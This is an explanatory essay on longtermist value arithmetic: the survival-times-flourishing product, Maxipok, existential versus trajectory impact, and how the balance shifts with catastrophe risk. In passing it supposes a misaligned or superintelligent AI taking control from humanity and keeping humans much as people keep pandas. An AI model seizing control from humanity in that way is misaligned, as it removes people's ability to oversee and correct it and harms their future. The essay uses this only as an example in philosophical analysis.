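# The Expected Value of the Future as the Probability of Survival Times the Value Given Survival

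## The two factors and how the formula is derived

The expected value of the long-term future is the average value of all the ways it might turn out, weighted by probability. Longtermists, who hold that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the far future, often approximate this average as the product of two numbers. The first is the probability that no existential catastrophe (an event that fixes the long-term future at a value near zero) occurs this century. The second is the expected value of the future if none occurs. The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell give the fullest derivation in the supplement to MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought. They call the two factors Surviving and Flourishing and write the product as S × F.

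S is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, so someone who puts the risk of catastrophe this century at 20% enters 0.8. F is a fraction of the value of the best feasible future, so F = 0.1 means that a future without catastrophe would on average achieve a tenth of that value. MacAskill's estimates in the opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), are close to these figures: a better than 80% chance of survival, and less than 10% of the best feasible value given survival. If S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, their product is 0.08.

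Suppose, for example, that only three futures are possible. A catastrophe has probability 0.2 and value 0, a mediocre future has probability 0.6 and value 0.02, and a good future has probability 0.2 and value 0.34. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives an expected value of 0 + 0.012 + 0.068 = 0.08. A conditional expectation is the same kind of average, taken over only the futures that meet some condition. Conditioning on survival removes the catastrophe and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, so that they sum to 1. The average is then 0.1, which is F. Neither surviving future in the example is worth 0.1, and an F of 0.1 is compatible with most surviving futures being worth much less than that and a few being worth much more.

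Any such average also depends on someone's probabilities. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, distinguishes a person's actual degrees of belief from evidential probabilities, which are how strongly the person's evidence supports each possibility. On either reading, S and F are an evaluator's estimates, so two people with different evidence can both use the formula correctly and enter different numbers.

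### Existential catastrophe and extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). His definition covers both the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth and a lasting and drastic loss of its potential. Bostrom sorted these outcomes into four classes, of which only "bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a very narrow range of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value.

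Greaves gives three reasons not to define the catastrophe as human extinction. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so at most *premature* extinction could be the catastrophe. Second, the disappearance of the biological species is not itself the concern. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into something else, or gave way to other beings with the intelligence and sentience that make human lives matter, there might be no loss from an impartial standpoint. Third, the definition leaves out cases that look about as bad as extinction. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small remnant lives at subsistence level forever, and an oppressive world regime that technology makes permanent.

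Human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe, according to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought. In one of its examples, a superintelligent AI takes control from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, yet conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. In the opposite case, a pandemic kills every human but leaves other species unharmed. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that some other species would then develop a civilisation, so even this event would leave a substantial probability of what they count as survival.

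How bad an event must be to qualify is less settled. Greaves comes close to defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, but grants that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that either 50% or 90% would be reasonable. That vagueness is harmless for many purposes, but it matters for the product S × F, which assigns zero value to futures after a catastrophe. If an event that halved the expected value of the future counted as a catastrophe, a great deal of value would remain after catastrophes, and the formula would be badly wrong. MacAskill and Trammell therefore need a much stricter threshold, and the derivation shows where it must lie.

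### Maxipok and Bostrom's reason for it

The best-known practical conclusion of this approach is Maxipok, Bostrom's rule from the same 2002 paper, which is to "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any outcome without existential disaster. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, noting that there are other moral objectives, and contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst case is least bad. Because nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, the worst case of every action includes imminent existential disaster, and maximin would imply that everyone should just enjoy the time left.

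Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gave the quantitative argument, starting from the resources that go unused while humanity stays on one planet. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² operations per second of computing power from each star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives room for about 10³⁸ simulated human minds at a time. Every century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore loses about 10³⁸ lives, or some 10²⁹ per second. Even if simulated minds are impossible, and each star instead supports 10¹⁰ biological humans, the loss still exceeds 10¹³ lives per second.

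Bostrom argued that these figures are a reason to prioritise safety, even though they seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people alive today could cause or prevent a delay of only years or decades. A civilisation that begins ten million years late loses about 1% of a billion-year future, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that the utilitarian rule to maximise expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!" The argument requires only the parts of utilitarianism on which a person's welfare matters no less because many others exist, and a good matters no less because it comes later. Bostrom allowed that even these conditions could be relaxed a little.

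### The derivation

By the value of a future, MacAskill and Trammell mean how much better or worse the universe is for containing intelligent life that began on Earth. The pleasures of aliens whom nobody from Earth ever affects fall outside this measure. They then divide the expected value of an action at the year 2100:

EV = EV(near-term) + EV(future)

This first line assumes *time-separability*, meaning that the values of different periods add together, at least approximately. The assumption fails if the value of a century depends on what came before it, for instance if a long history of improvement is better than the same centuries in reverse order.

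The next assumption is *longtermism*, which justifies dropping the near-term part. If longtermism is true, the best available action must also be close to the best when judged by EV(future) alone. Someone who gives extra moral weight to people alive today would keep the near-term part, and MacAskill notes that obligations to the present generation generally favour work on survival.

What follows is pure arithmetic. Every future either contains an existential catastrophe this century or does not. The sum that defines the expected value therefore splits into two sums, one over the surviving futures and one over the catastrophic ones. Dividing the sum over surviving futures by their total probability S turns it into a conditional average, and multiplying by S restores it. The same manoeuvre with 1 − S works for the catastrophes. The result is an instance of the law of total expectation:

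EV(future) = S × E[V | survival] + (1 − S) × E[V | catastrophe]

Here V is the value of the future and the vertical bar means "given". The equation holds for any values and any way of drawing the line between survival and catastrophe, so nobody who accepts the probabilities can object to the derivation so far.

Measuring V requires a scale. The choice of zero point and unit is arbitrary for someone who maximises expected value, because adding the same amount to the value of every future, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, does not change the ranking of actions. Similarly, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which day is warmest. MacAskill and Trammell set the total extinction of Earth-originating life at 0 and the best feasible future at 1.

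Now comes the assumption that gives the formula its shape, that *catastrophe is worth nothing*. MacAskill and Trammell begin with a strict version. Survival means that nothing has happened by 2100 to lock the world into a future of exactly zero value, where a lock-in is the entry into a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Under this definition E[V | catastrophe] is zero, and the second term vanishes:

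EV(future) = S × E[V | survival]

Under this definition, a catastrophe occurs when its outcome becomes settled, which may be long before the outcome itself. An event in 2090 that made extinction by 2200 unavoidable would count as a catastrophe of this century. A dictatorship that became permanent this century would also count, even if its subjects still hoped to overthrow it. Greaves uses this case to distinguish a catastrophe from the discovery that one has happened.

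A civilisation that reaches 2100 in good order can still come to grief afterwards. Let L be the probability of surviving the later centuries, given survival of this one. By "later centuries" MacAskill and Trammell mean a very long but finite period, say the next billion years, since surviving for ever is probably impossible. Splitting the surviving futures in the same way as before gives

E[V | survival] = L × E[V | survival in both periods] + (1 − L) × E[V | survival now, catastrophe later]

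They set the last term to about zero on the ground that nearly all expected value lies in the very distant future, so that *an early end is worth almost nothing*. That is plausible for a civilisation that collapses in the year 3000. It is much less so for one that lasts half a billion years and then collapses, and a simple division into surviving and not surviving the period has no good place for such a case. With the term gone, what remains is

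EV(future) ≈ S × L × E[V | survival in both periods]

The last assumption is that *later survival is constant*: no action open to people now changes L, and L is the same for all the actions under comparison. Dividing every option by the same positive number cannot change which comes out ahead, so L can go. If L is one half, two actions worth 0.04 and 0.05 become worth 0.08 and 0.10, with the same winner by the same ratio. MacAskill and Trammell concede that the assumption is not strictly true and argue that relaxing it would help their case, a matter for the later discussion of risks beyond this century. Writing F for the remaining conditional expectation gives the product:

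EV′(future) ≈ S × F

The prime marks the division by L. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, their product, 0.08, is the expected share of the best feasible value only if survival after 2100 is certain. If the chance of later survival is one half, the expected share is 0.04, and 0.08 is useful only for ranking actions. F is also slightly narrower than "the value of the future if this century goes well", because it is now conditional on later centuries avoiding catastrophe too. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive; if surviving futures were bad on average, raising S would do harm.

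### Near-zero value and the best feasible future

The strict definition makes the second term exactly zero, but it misclassifies most of the familiar dangers. Hardly any disaster short of the extinction of all Earth-originating life has a value of exactly zero. On many views, a takeover by a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would leave at least a little value or disvalue. It would therefore count as survival with a very low F. So would nearly everything else that longtermists work to prevent, which means that almost none of their work would change S.

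MacAskill and Trammell therefore loosen the definition. Survival now means that nothing has happened to essentially guarantee a future of *near*-zero value, meaning a value between −0.001 and 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1. They consider this a natural way to make precise what people already mean by avoiding existential catastrophe, and so think a strict follower of Maxipok would work only on S.

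The band is narrow, but outcomes within it can still have a great deal of value in absolute terms. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. Suppose the best feasible future makes good use of a large share of them, and value grows in proportion to the resources used. Then a happy civilisation that can never leave its own solar system falls well inside the band, and the event that confined it there was an existential catastrophe. Someone who finds that absurd probably rejects the assumption that value is proportional to resources. If value instead levels off as resources grow, the same civilisation might be near the top of the scale.

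Drawing the line by value also divides events that seem to belong together. Some AI takeovers and human coups count as catastrophes because they leave almost nothing of value, while others count as survival with a low F. MacAskill and Trammell admit that this can be unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but decided against it because the boundary of human control is blurry and because a future outside human control need not have near-zero value, so the second term would no longer vanish. They add that some people should be trying to improve such futures. Futures with astronomical amounts of suffering also fall under F, because their value is far below zero rather than close to it.

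MacAskill and Trammell assign a value of 1 to the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th centile of the evaluator's probability distribution over value. The evaluator therefore gives only a one in ten thousand chance to the future turning out better than this. Those better futures have values above 1. If the evaluator believed that they were enormously better than the best feasible future, they could raise the average a lot despite being rare, and F could in principle exceed 1.

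The yardstick is based on the evaluator's own beliefs, so it changes when those beliefs change. Somebody who learns that the best futures are less good than they seemed, but that civilisation will probably achieve a larger share of their value, may have to raise F while lowering the expected value of the future. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this problem by keeping the original yardstick fixed when they compare F before and after new information. The yardstick also depends a little on S, because the centile covers all futures, including the catastrophic ones. The best 0.01% of all futures are the best 0.0125% of surviving futures when S is 0.8, but the best 0.2% when S is 0.05. A pessimist about survival therefore measures F against a somewhat less exceptional future than an optimist does.

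### How large an error the tolerance allows

Replacing "exactly zero" with "near zero" means that the second term no longer disappears. It is merely small, and one can work out how small. Write c for the average value of the futures in which a catastrophe occurs. If each of them lies inside the band, c is somewhere between −0.001 and 0.001. Taking later survival as certain for the moment, the full expression is

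EV(future) = S × F + (1 − S) × c

and the product alone is wrong by at most 0.001 × (1 − S). Whether that is a lot depends on the size of the product.

| S | F | Product S × F | Largest error | Error as a share of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 0.25% |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00095 | 19% |
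| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.00095 | 190% |

The error is negligible at MacAskill's illustrative figures. In the bottom row it is nearly twice the product, and the true expected value could lie anywhere from −0.00045 to 0.00145, so even its sign is uncertain. The approximation fails when catastrophe is very likely and survival is worth little, because most of the probability is then in the term that the formula discards, and the remaining term is too small to outweigh it. To keep the error below a tenth of the product, F must exceed 0.01 × (1 − S)/S, which is 0.0025 when S is 0.8 and 0.19 when S is 0.05.

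These are the worst cases the tolerance permits. If most catastrophes are extinctions of all Earth-originating life, their value is zero by stipulation and c is much closer to zero. But the errors could also be larger. A catastrophe only has to "essentially guarantee" a near-zero future, so a small remaining chance of a valuable future could move the average outside the tolerance. The derivation also divides by L, which enlarges every term, including the discarded one, so the errors in the table double if later survival has a probability of one half.

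How much this failure matters also depends on what the product is used for. An action that raises only S gains F − c for each unit of S, whereas the product alone would give F. In the bottom row of the table, the product's estimate of this gain is off by at most 10%, although its estimate of the total is off by 190%. An action that raises F gains S for each unit of F, and here the product has no error. So a pessimist can still get tolerable answers from the product when comparing work on survival with work on quality, even where it is useless for estimating the value of the future. But the pessimist can't use it to evaluate actions that make catastrophes themselves less bad or worse, because it has no term for the value of a catastrophe. Whether such actions deserve attention depends on how far the value of real catastrophes is from zero, a question that comes up again later.

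### Why survival is not the only thing that counts

The value of an action x is roughly S(x) × F(x), the probability of survival times the value of the future given survival. Ranking actions by S alone matches ranking them by the product only if F(x) is much the same for every action being compared. Even if the future is worth a great deal when civilisation survives and about nothing when it does not, it does not follow that an action's value is proportional to how much it raises the chance of survival. Those premises concern how surviving futures compare with catastrophes, not how surviving futures compare with each other.

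Bostrom's argument from astronomical waste does not supply that missing premise, because it compares safety only with speed. A delay does lower F, but realistic delays last a few decades out of billions of years, so the loss is tiny and safety matters far more than speed. A permanent change in how civilisation uses its resources can lower F much more, because it affects all of those billions of years. If such a change removed 5% of the value at every future time, F would fall by 5%, which by Bostrom's arithmetic is as bad as a delay of at least 50 million years.

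*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that actions of this kind exist, because several lock-ins could happen within the lifetimes of people now alive. Its examples are a permanent world government, decisions about the legal rights of digital beings, and the allocation of resources in space. People might postpone such decisions or influence how they turn out without changing the probability of catastrophe. One could still defend Maxipok by claiming that, whatever anyone does, nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to one very high value. The paper calls this claim Dichotomy. If it is true, no action could change F much. But Dichotomy is a substantive claim about the future, and writing expected value as a product gives no evidence for it.

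Without some such thesis, following Maxipok can lead to the worse of two actions. In a hypothetical case from *Beyond Existential Risk*, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. Under Maxipok, governments should form the world government, because S rises from 0.99 to 1. But the product of the two factors falls by about 4%, from 0.99 × F to 1 × 0.95 × F. The comparison doesn't depend on the size of F or on risks that the decision doesn't affect, because these multiply both products equally. The world government would be worth having only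 if it lowered the value of the future by less than 1%.

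## Comparing a gain in survival with a gain in quality

Suppose that an action raises S by ΔS and F by ΔF. The product then grows by

(S + ΔS) × (F + ΔF) − S × F = F × ΔS + S × ΔF + ΔS × ΔF

If both changes are small, the last term is one small number multiplied by another and hardly matters. Dropping it gives the marginal rule, in which d stands for a very small change:

dEV = F × dS + S × dF

A gain in survival is multiplied by F because preventing a catastrophe secures a future worth F on average, provided the rescued futures resemble the other surviving ones. If surviving futures were worthless, there would be no reason to raise S. A gain in quality is multiplied by S because it counts only if civilisation survives. At S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, an extra percentage point of survival adds 0.001 to the product and an extra percentage point of quality adds 0.008. An action that achieved both would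 add 0.0091, which is 0.0001 more than the marginal rule gives.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok* points out that the case for improving surviving futures does not make existential risk reduction less valuable in absolute terms. For example, if someone lowers their estimate of F because they now think the best feasible future is better than they had assumed, a percentage point of survival is worth as much as before, although it is a smaller share of the value of that best future.

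Dividing the marginal rule by S × F puts it in terms of percentages:

dEV / EV = dS / S + dF / F

So a 1% rise in either factor raises the product by 1%, and a 1% fall in one cancels a 1% rise in the other. For large changes the percentages compound instead of adding, but multiplying either factor by some number still multiplies the product by that number. MacAskill uses this to work out how much quality would have to improve to match eliminating the risk of catastrophe. Raising S from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the product by 1.25, so F would have to rise by a quarter, from 10% to 12.5%. The required proportion is the same wherever F starts, so if F were 40%, it would have to reach 50%. But if F is already higher than S, no improvement in quality can match eliminating the risk, because F would have to exceed the best feasible value. With F at 90%, for example, it would have to reach 112.5%.

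### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Some decisions move the factors too far for the marginal rule to be accurate. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, gives an exact formula for these cases. It compares an action x with a baseline action b, in which the agent simply wastes the time or money under their control. Let C be the event of an existential catastrophe and V the value of the future. Then:

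- P_x is the probability that C does not occur if the agent does x.
- K_x is the expected value of V if the agent does x and C does not occur.
- P_b and K_b are the same two quantities for the baseline.
- ΔEV_x is the overall impact of x, meaning how much more expected value it has than the baseline.

P and K are therefore S and F for a particular action, except that K can be in any unit. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the overall impact is

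ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's existential impact, the part of its expected value that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. They call the second term its trajectory impact, the part that comes from changing the value of the future given survival. Multiplying out the brackets cancels the two P_x × K_b terms and leaves P_x × K_x − P_b × K_b, the difference between the two products.

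The formula is exact because it keeps the small term that the marginal rule drops, which here is (P_x − P_b) × (K_x − K_b). This cross term is the extra value of having a better future in the additional cases where civilisation survives. It belongs no more to one factor than to the other, but the formula assigns all of it to trajectory impact, by multiplying the change in K by the new probability of survival instead of the old one. Subtracting in the other order is just as correct:

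ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b) × K_x + P_b × (K_x − K_b)

Now the cross term falls under existential impact. This makes no practical difference for small changes, but for large ones it can reverse which kind of impact matters more. Suppose an action raises P from 0.5 to 0.8 and K from 0.1 to 0.2, so that the product rises by 0.11. In MacAskill and Assadi's order, existential impact is 0.03 and trajectory impact is 0.08. In the other order, they are 0.06 and 0.05. So when both factors change a lot, there is no fact about how much of an action's value comes from survival.

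There is still a good reason to prefer MacAskill and Assadi's order. K_b is the same for every action, so ranking actions by existential impact is the same as ranking them by the probability of survival, which is what someone following Maxipok tries to maximise. In the other order, two actions that make survival equally likely could differ in existential impact because one also improves the future.

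MacAskill and Assadi use existential impact to define Maxipok precisely, as the claim that in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. For example, "near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the maximum possible impact, and "close to near-best" could mean 88%. An altruist who accepts this claim can consider only the actions that do most for survival without missing any of the best ones.

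### The case of the strong world government

The choice about a strong world government is a case where the two kinds of impact have opposite signs. Take the baseline to be forming no such government, and write K for the value of the future in that case, given survival. The government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% and the value of the future by 5%, which gives

existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × K = +0.01K

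trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95K − K) = −0.05K

overall impact = −0.04K

Maxipok counts only the +0.01K and so recommends the worse option. The order of subtraction hardly matters here, since the other order gives +0.0095K and −0.0495K. The case also conflicts with the precise version of Maxipok, because declining to form the government is the best option overall but has no existential impact.

One commenter on *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, replied that Maxipok is a heuristic. The commenter argued that it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might have adopted, and that nobody should expect it to be right every time. Bostrom did call it a rule of thumb, and the reply is fair to any single counterexample. MacAskill and Assadi stipulate the 1% and the 5%,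 so their case shows that survival and quality can conflict but gives no evidence of how often they do.

The comments also give a reason to think that such conflicts are rare. Perhaps most lock-ins that would predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could have had. Permanent losses of 5% would then be unusual, and the larger losses would count as existential catastrophes, which people following Maxipok would already try to prevent. But whether they count depends on the definition. If a lock-in reduced the value of the future from 0.1 to 0.01, nine tenths of the value would be lost, but the remainder would still be ten times the 0.001 limit that MacAskill and Trammell set for near-zero value. On their definition this is survival with a low F, and someone who maximised S alone would have no reason to prevent it.

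Another commenter defended Maxipok as easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. This practical advantage of the rule could outweigh some errors like the one about the world government.

### Three measures of scale

Whether the risk of catastrophe is a bigger problem than the low quality of surviving futures depends on the unit of comparison. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the supplement in which MacAskill and Trammell derive the product, uses two units: a percentage point of each factor, and a 1% cut in each factor's shortfall, which is its distance from 1. A third, equally natural unit is a 1% rise in each factor. At S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.9, and the three comparisons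 come out as follows.

| Change made to each factor | Gain from changing S | Gain from changing F | Ratio, F to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 | 8 to 1 |
| 1% cut in the shortfall | 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002 | 0.009 × 0.8 = 0.0072 | 36 to 1 |
| 1% rise in the factor | 0.008 × 0.1 = 0.0008 | 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 | 1 to 1 |

All three rows describe the same world and differ only in how far each factor moves. In the first row, both factors move equally far, and the gain in F is worth 8 times the gain in S. Cutting both shortfalls by 1% moves F 4.5 times as far as S, because F's shortfall is 4.5 times as large, so the gain in F is worth 8 × 4.5 = 36 times the gain in S. Raising both factors by 1% moves S 8 times as far as F, which exactly cancels F's 8 to 1 advantage.

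MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare cuts in the shortfall, and MacAskill gives the ratio of 36 to 1 in the opening essay by comparing complete solutions. In his example, the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible value. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would give an 80% chance of an extra 90% of that value, a gain of 72%. A 1% cut in each shortfall gives the same ratio because the product is linear in each factor when the other is fixed.

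The gains of 2% and 72% add up to 74%, but the expected value of the future is 8%, which is 92% short of the best. The remaining 18% is again the cross term, which can be gained only by solving both problems.

In the table below, the rows for 36, 361 and 9,801 come from MacAskill's table of relative scale, and the top row comes from the supplement. The percentage-point figures show how much of each ratio comes from the choice of unit.

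| S | F | Ratio for one percentage point | Ratio for an equal cut in the shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

The ratio of the gain from raising F to the gain from raising S is S/F when each rises by one percentage point. When each shortfall is cut by the same proportion, the ratio is S/F multiplied by (1 − F)/(1 − S). In the last two rows F equals 1 − S, so S/F and (1 − F)/(1 − S) are equal and their product is a square: 361 is 19 squared and 9,801 is 99 squared. For a 1% relative rise in each factor, the ratio would be 1 in every row.

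The preference for shortfalls comes from a standard way of comparing causes. In *Prospecting for Gold*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) broke the value of a little extra work on a problem into three factors. Scale is the value of solving an extra 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in work would solve. Uncrowdedness is one divided by the amount of work people already do. Multiplying scale by tractability cancels the percentage of the problem solved, so any percentage works as long as both factors use the same one.

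For example, suppose that a certain grant could either raise S by 0.2 percentage points or raise F by 0.05 percentage points. The gains are 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002 and 0.0005 × 0.8 = 0.0004, so spending it on quality does twice as much good. Each measure of scale gives this answer when the measure of progress matches it:

- In percentage points, quality has 8 times the scale, but the grant makes a quarter as much progress on it.
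- In cuts to the shortfall, quality has 36 times the scale, but the grant makes an eighteenth as much progress on it.
- In percentage rises, the scale is equal, and the grant makes twice as much progress on quality.

Someone who mixed the two measures, taking the 36 to 1 ratio of scale from MacAskill but estimating progress in percentage points, would conclude that improving quality was nine times as good as improving survival instead of twice as good. The ratio compares what is at stake in each problem. It has no bearing on priorities until somebody estimates how much effort it takes to remove 1% of each shortfall, which can't be worked out from S and F.

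The size of the shortfall also depends on the value assigned to the best feasible future. Suppose an evaluator decides that the best feasible future is twice as good as they had thought, and changes no other belief. F falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the percentage-point ratio rises from 8 to 16, and the shortfall ratio rises from 36 to 76, but no available action becomes better or worse relative to another. There is more to gain in principle, which might prompt someone to look for ways to gain it. MacAskill's break-even figure is less sensitive to this change, because F must still rise by a quarter to match the elimination of all catastrophe risk.

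When F is extremely small, the comparison can depend almost entirely on the choice of measure. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's response to the series, considers whether the value of the future might be the product of hundreds of factors. Surviving futures might then be worth on average only 10⁻²⁰ as much as a near-best one, and the response concludes that work on quality is probably more important than work on survival, even if quality is extremely hard to improve. If S is 0.8, the shortfall ratio would be about 4 × 10²⁰ to 1. But cutting the shortfall in F by 1% would mean raising F from 10⁻²⁰ to about 0.01, which multiplies the value of the future by 10¹⁸. If hundreds of factors all have to go well, improving one or two of them would not raise F nearly that much. A given percentage increase in F would still be worth exactly as much as the same percentage increase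 in S, so the conclusion needs some reason to think that people can multiply F by far more than they can multiply S. That could be true, since S cannot rise above 1 and F has a lot of room to increase, but a low F is not enough to show that people can increase it that much.

Someone who is uncertain about S and F should average the gains from survival and from quality before dividing one by the other. MacAskill remarks in a footnote that the expected relative scale might be larger than one's median estimate, for anyone who gives some probability to the more extreme ratios. That is correct as arithmetic, but an average of ratios is a poor guide to action. Suppose that someone thinks S and F are equally likely to be 0.8 and 0.1 or 0.99 and 0.01, measured against the same best feasible future. The ratios are 36 and 9,801, which average about 4,900. Completely solving the risk of catastrophe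 would add 0.02 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second, or 0.01005 on average. Completely solving low quality would add 0.72 or 0.9801, or 0.85005 on average. The ratio of these average gains is about 85. The figure of 9,801 is so high mainly because there is almost nothing to gain from survival in that case, and a case where little is at stake should have little influence on the average. MacAskill and Trammell's own overall estimate, on the order of 100 to 1, is much closer to 85 than to 4,900.

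### Work that affects both factors

These comparisons treat survival and quality as separate things to work on, but some critics doubt that real work divides this way. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to increase the value of futures where we survive. The question concerned the best use of the next undecided worker or funder, and "our" meant all intelligent life that began on Earth. One participant in the *Discussion Thread* partly rejected the question because much work affects both. Another observed that policy work on global catastrophes deals with many threats besides literal extinction.

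Some of this disagreement is about definitions. An AI that killed all humans and carried on by itself would be intelligent life that began on Earth, so under the debate's wording, most work on preventing AI takeover counted as improving surviving futures. One voter found this so far from the ordinary meaning of extinction that they ignored it. An organiser then considered counting a takeover as extinction if the AI had no moral value, and a participant asked what would happen if one component of the AI had a small amount. Under MacAskill and Trammell's near-zero band, a trace of value would not be enough for a catastrophe to count as survival. But classic takeover scenarios would then not count as survival either, as they did under the debate's wording, so an estimate of how much "survival work" achieves under one definition cannot be used under the other.

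Moving the line between catastrophe and survival changes how an action's value divides between the two factors, but not the total. Suppose that extinction has a probability of 0.1, an AI takeover of zero value also has a probability of 0.1, and all other futures are worth 0.1 on average. A safety programme reduces the probability of takeover by 0.01. If takeover counts as catastrophe, S rises from 0.8 to 0.81, F stays at 0.1, and the whole gain of 0.001 is existential impact. If only extinction counts, S stays at 0.9, F rises from about 0.0889 to 0.09, and the same gain is all trajectory impact. Classifying the programme as survival work or quality work therefore makes no difference to whether anyone should fund it.

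The value of the future can be factored in other ways. In the forum discussion *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill objected that the term "existential risk" blurs two ways of affecting the future. He was replying to a post that models the value of the future as its average value over time multiplied by its duration, and he observed that this model naturally suggests improving the future by raising the average or extending the duration. A permanent dictatorship that destroyed nearly all value would count as a failure of survival in S × F, but as a long future with a very low average value in the post's model. The philosopher Toby Ord goes further in *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* and draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve. The value of the future is the area under the curve, and the value of an action is the area between the old curve and the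 new one. This method avoids having to draw a line between survival and catastrophe, but anyone using it must estimate the whole curve.

The complaint that many actions affect both factors is correct, but the formula for overall impact allows for this. Every action has both a P_x and a K_x, and an action that changes both factors has two non-zero terms. The complaint does undermine using a ratio like 36 to 1 to choose between whole fields of work, as if each field affected only one factor.

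If the actions that did most for survival always did most for quality too, that would be another reason to go back to maximising survival alone. MacAskill and Trammell answer that when there are many options and two variables are imperfectly correlated, the option that is highest on one variable generally doesn't have the highest product. This is a good reason to expect that the action with the highest S will not be the best, but the loss from choosing it could still be small if the correlation is strong or if F varies much less than S among the options.

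An international agreement to slow the development of advanced AI would plausibly affect both factors. MacAskill and Assadi list such agreements among the non-drastic ways to improve the future, because they would give humanity more time to deliberate, and the same delay might allow more safety research. Suppose an agreement would raise S from 0.8 to 0.82 and F from 0.1 to 0.105. Its existential impact is 0.002 and its trajectory impact is 0.0041, for a total of 0.0061. A rival programme of technical safety research would raise S to 0.84 and leave F unchanged, for a total of 0.004. The research is the better choice under Maxipok because it raises S more, but the agreement adds more expected value.

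The estimate for F is much the harder of the two to defend, so it helps to know how much the choice depends on it. The research programme would bring the product to 0.084. With S at 0.82, the agreement would match that if F were about 0.1024. People who disagree about how much a delay would affect the quality of the future can therefore still prefer the agreement to the research programme, if they all expect it to raise F by more than about 2.4%. If they expect it to lower F by more than about 2.4%, perhaps because enforcing it would concentrate power, then the agreement is worse than doing nothing, even though it makes survival more likely.

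## How the balance shifts as catastrophe becomes less likely

When the probability of catastrophe is 20%, the potential gain from improving quality is 36 times the potential gain from improving survival. This ratio can be far larger or smaller at other probabilities. If q is the probability of catastrophe, then S = 1 − q. Eliminating the risk would add F × q to the product, and making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add S × (1 − F). In the table, F is fixed at 0.1 and q varies.

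| q | Left to gain from survival | Left to gain from quality | Ratio, quality to survival | Value of one point of survival | Value of one point of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.855 | 171 | 0.001 | 0.0095 |
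| 1% | 0.001 | 0.891 | 891 | 0.001 | 0.0099 |

### Where the two problems are equally large

Setting the two totals equal gives the crossover:

S × (1 − F) = F × (1 − S)

S − S × F = F − S × F

S = F

Eliminating the risk raises S to 1, so the product equals F, while perfecting quality raises F to 1, so the product equals S. Perfecting quality is therefore better whenever S is larger than F.

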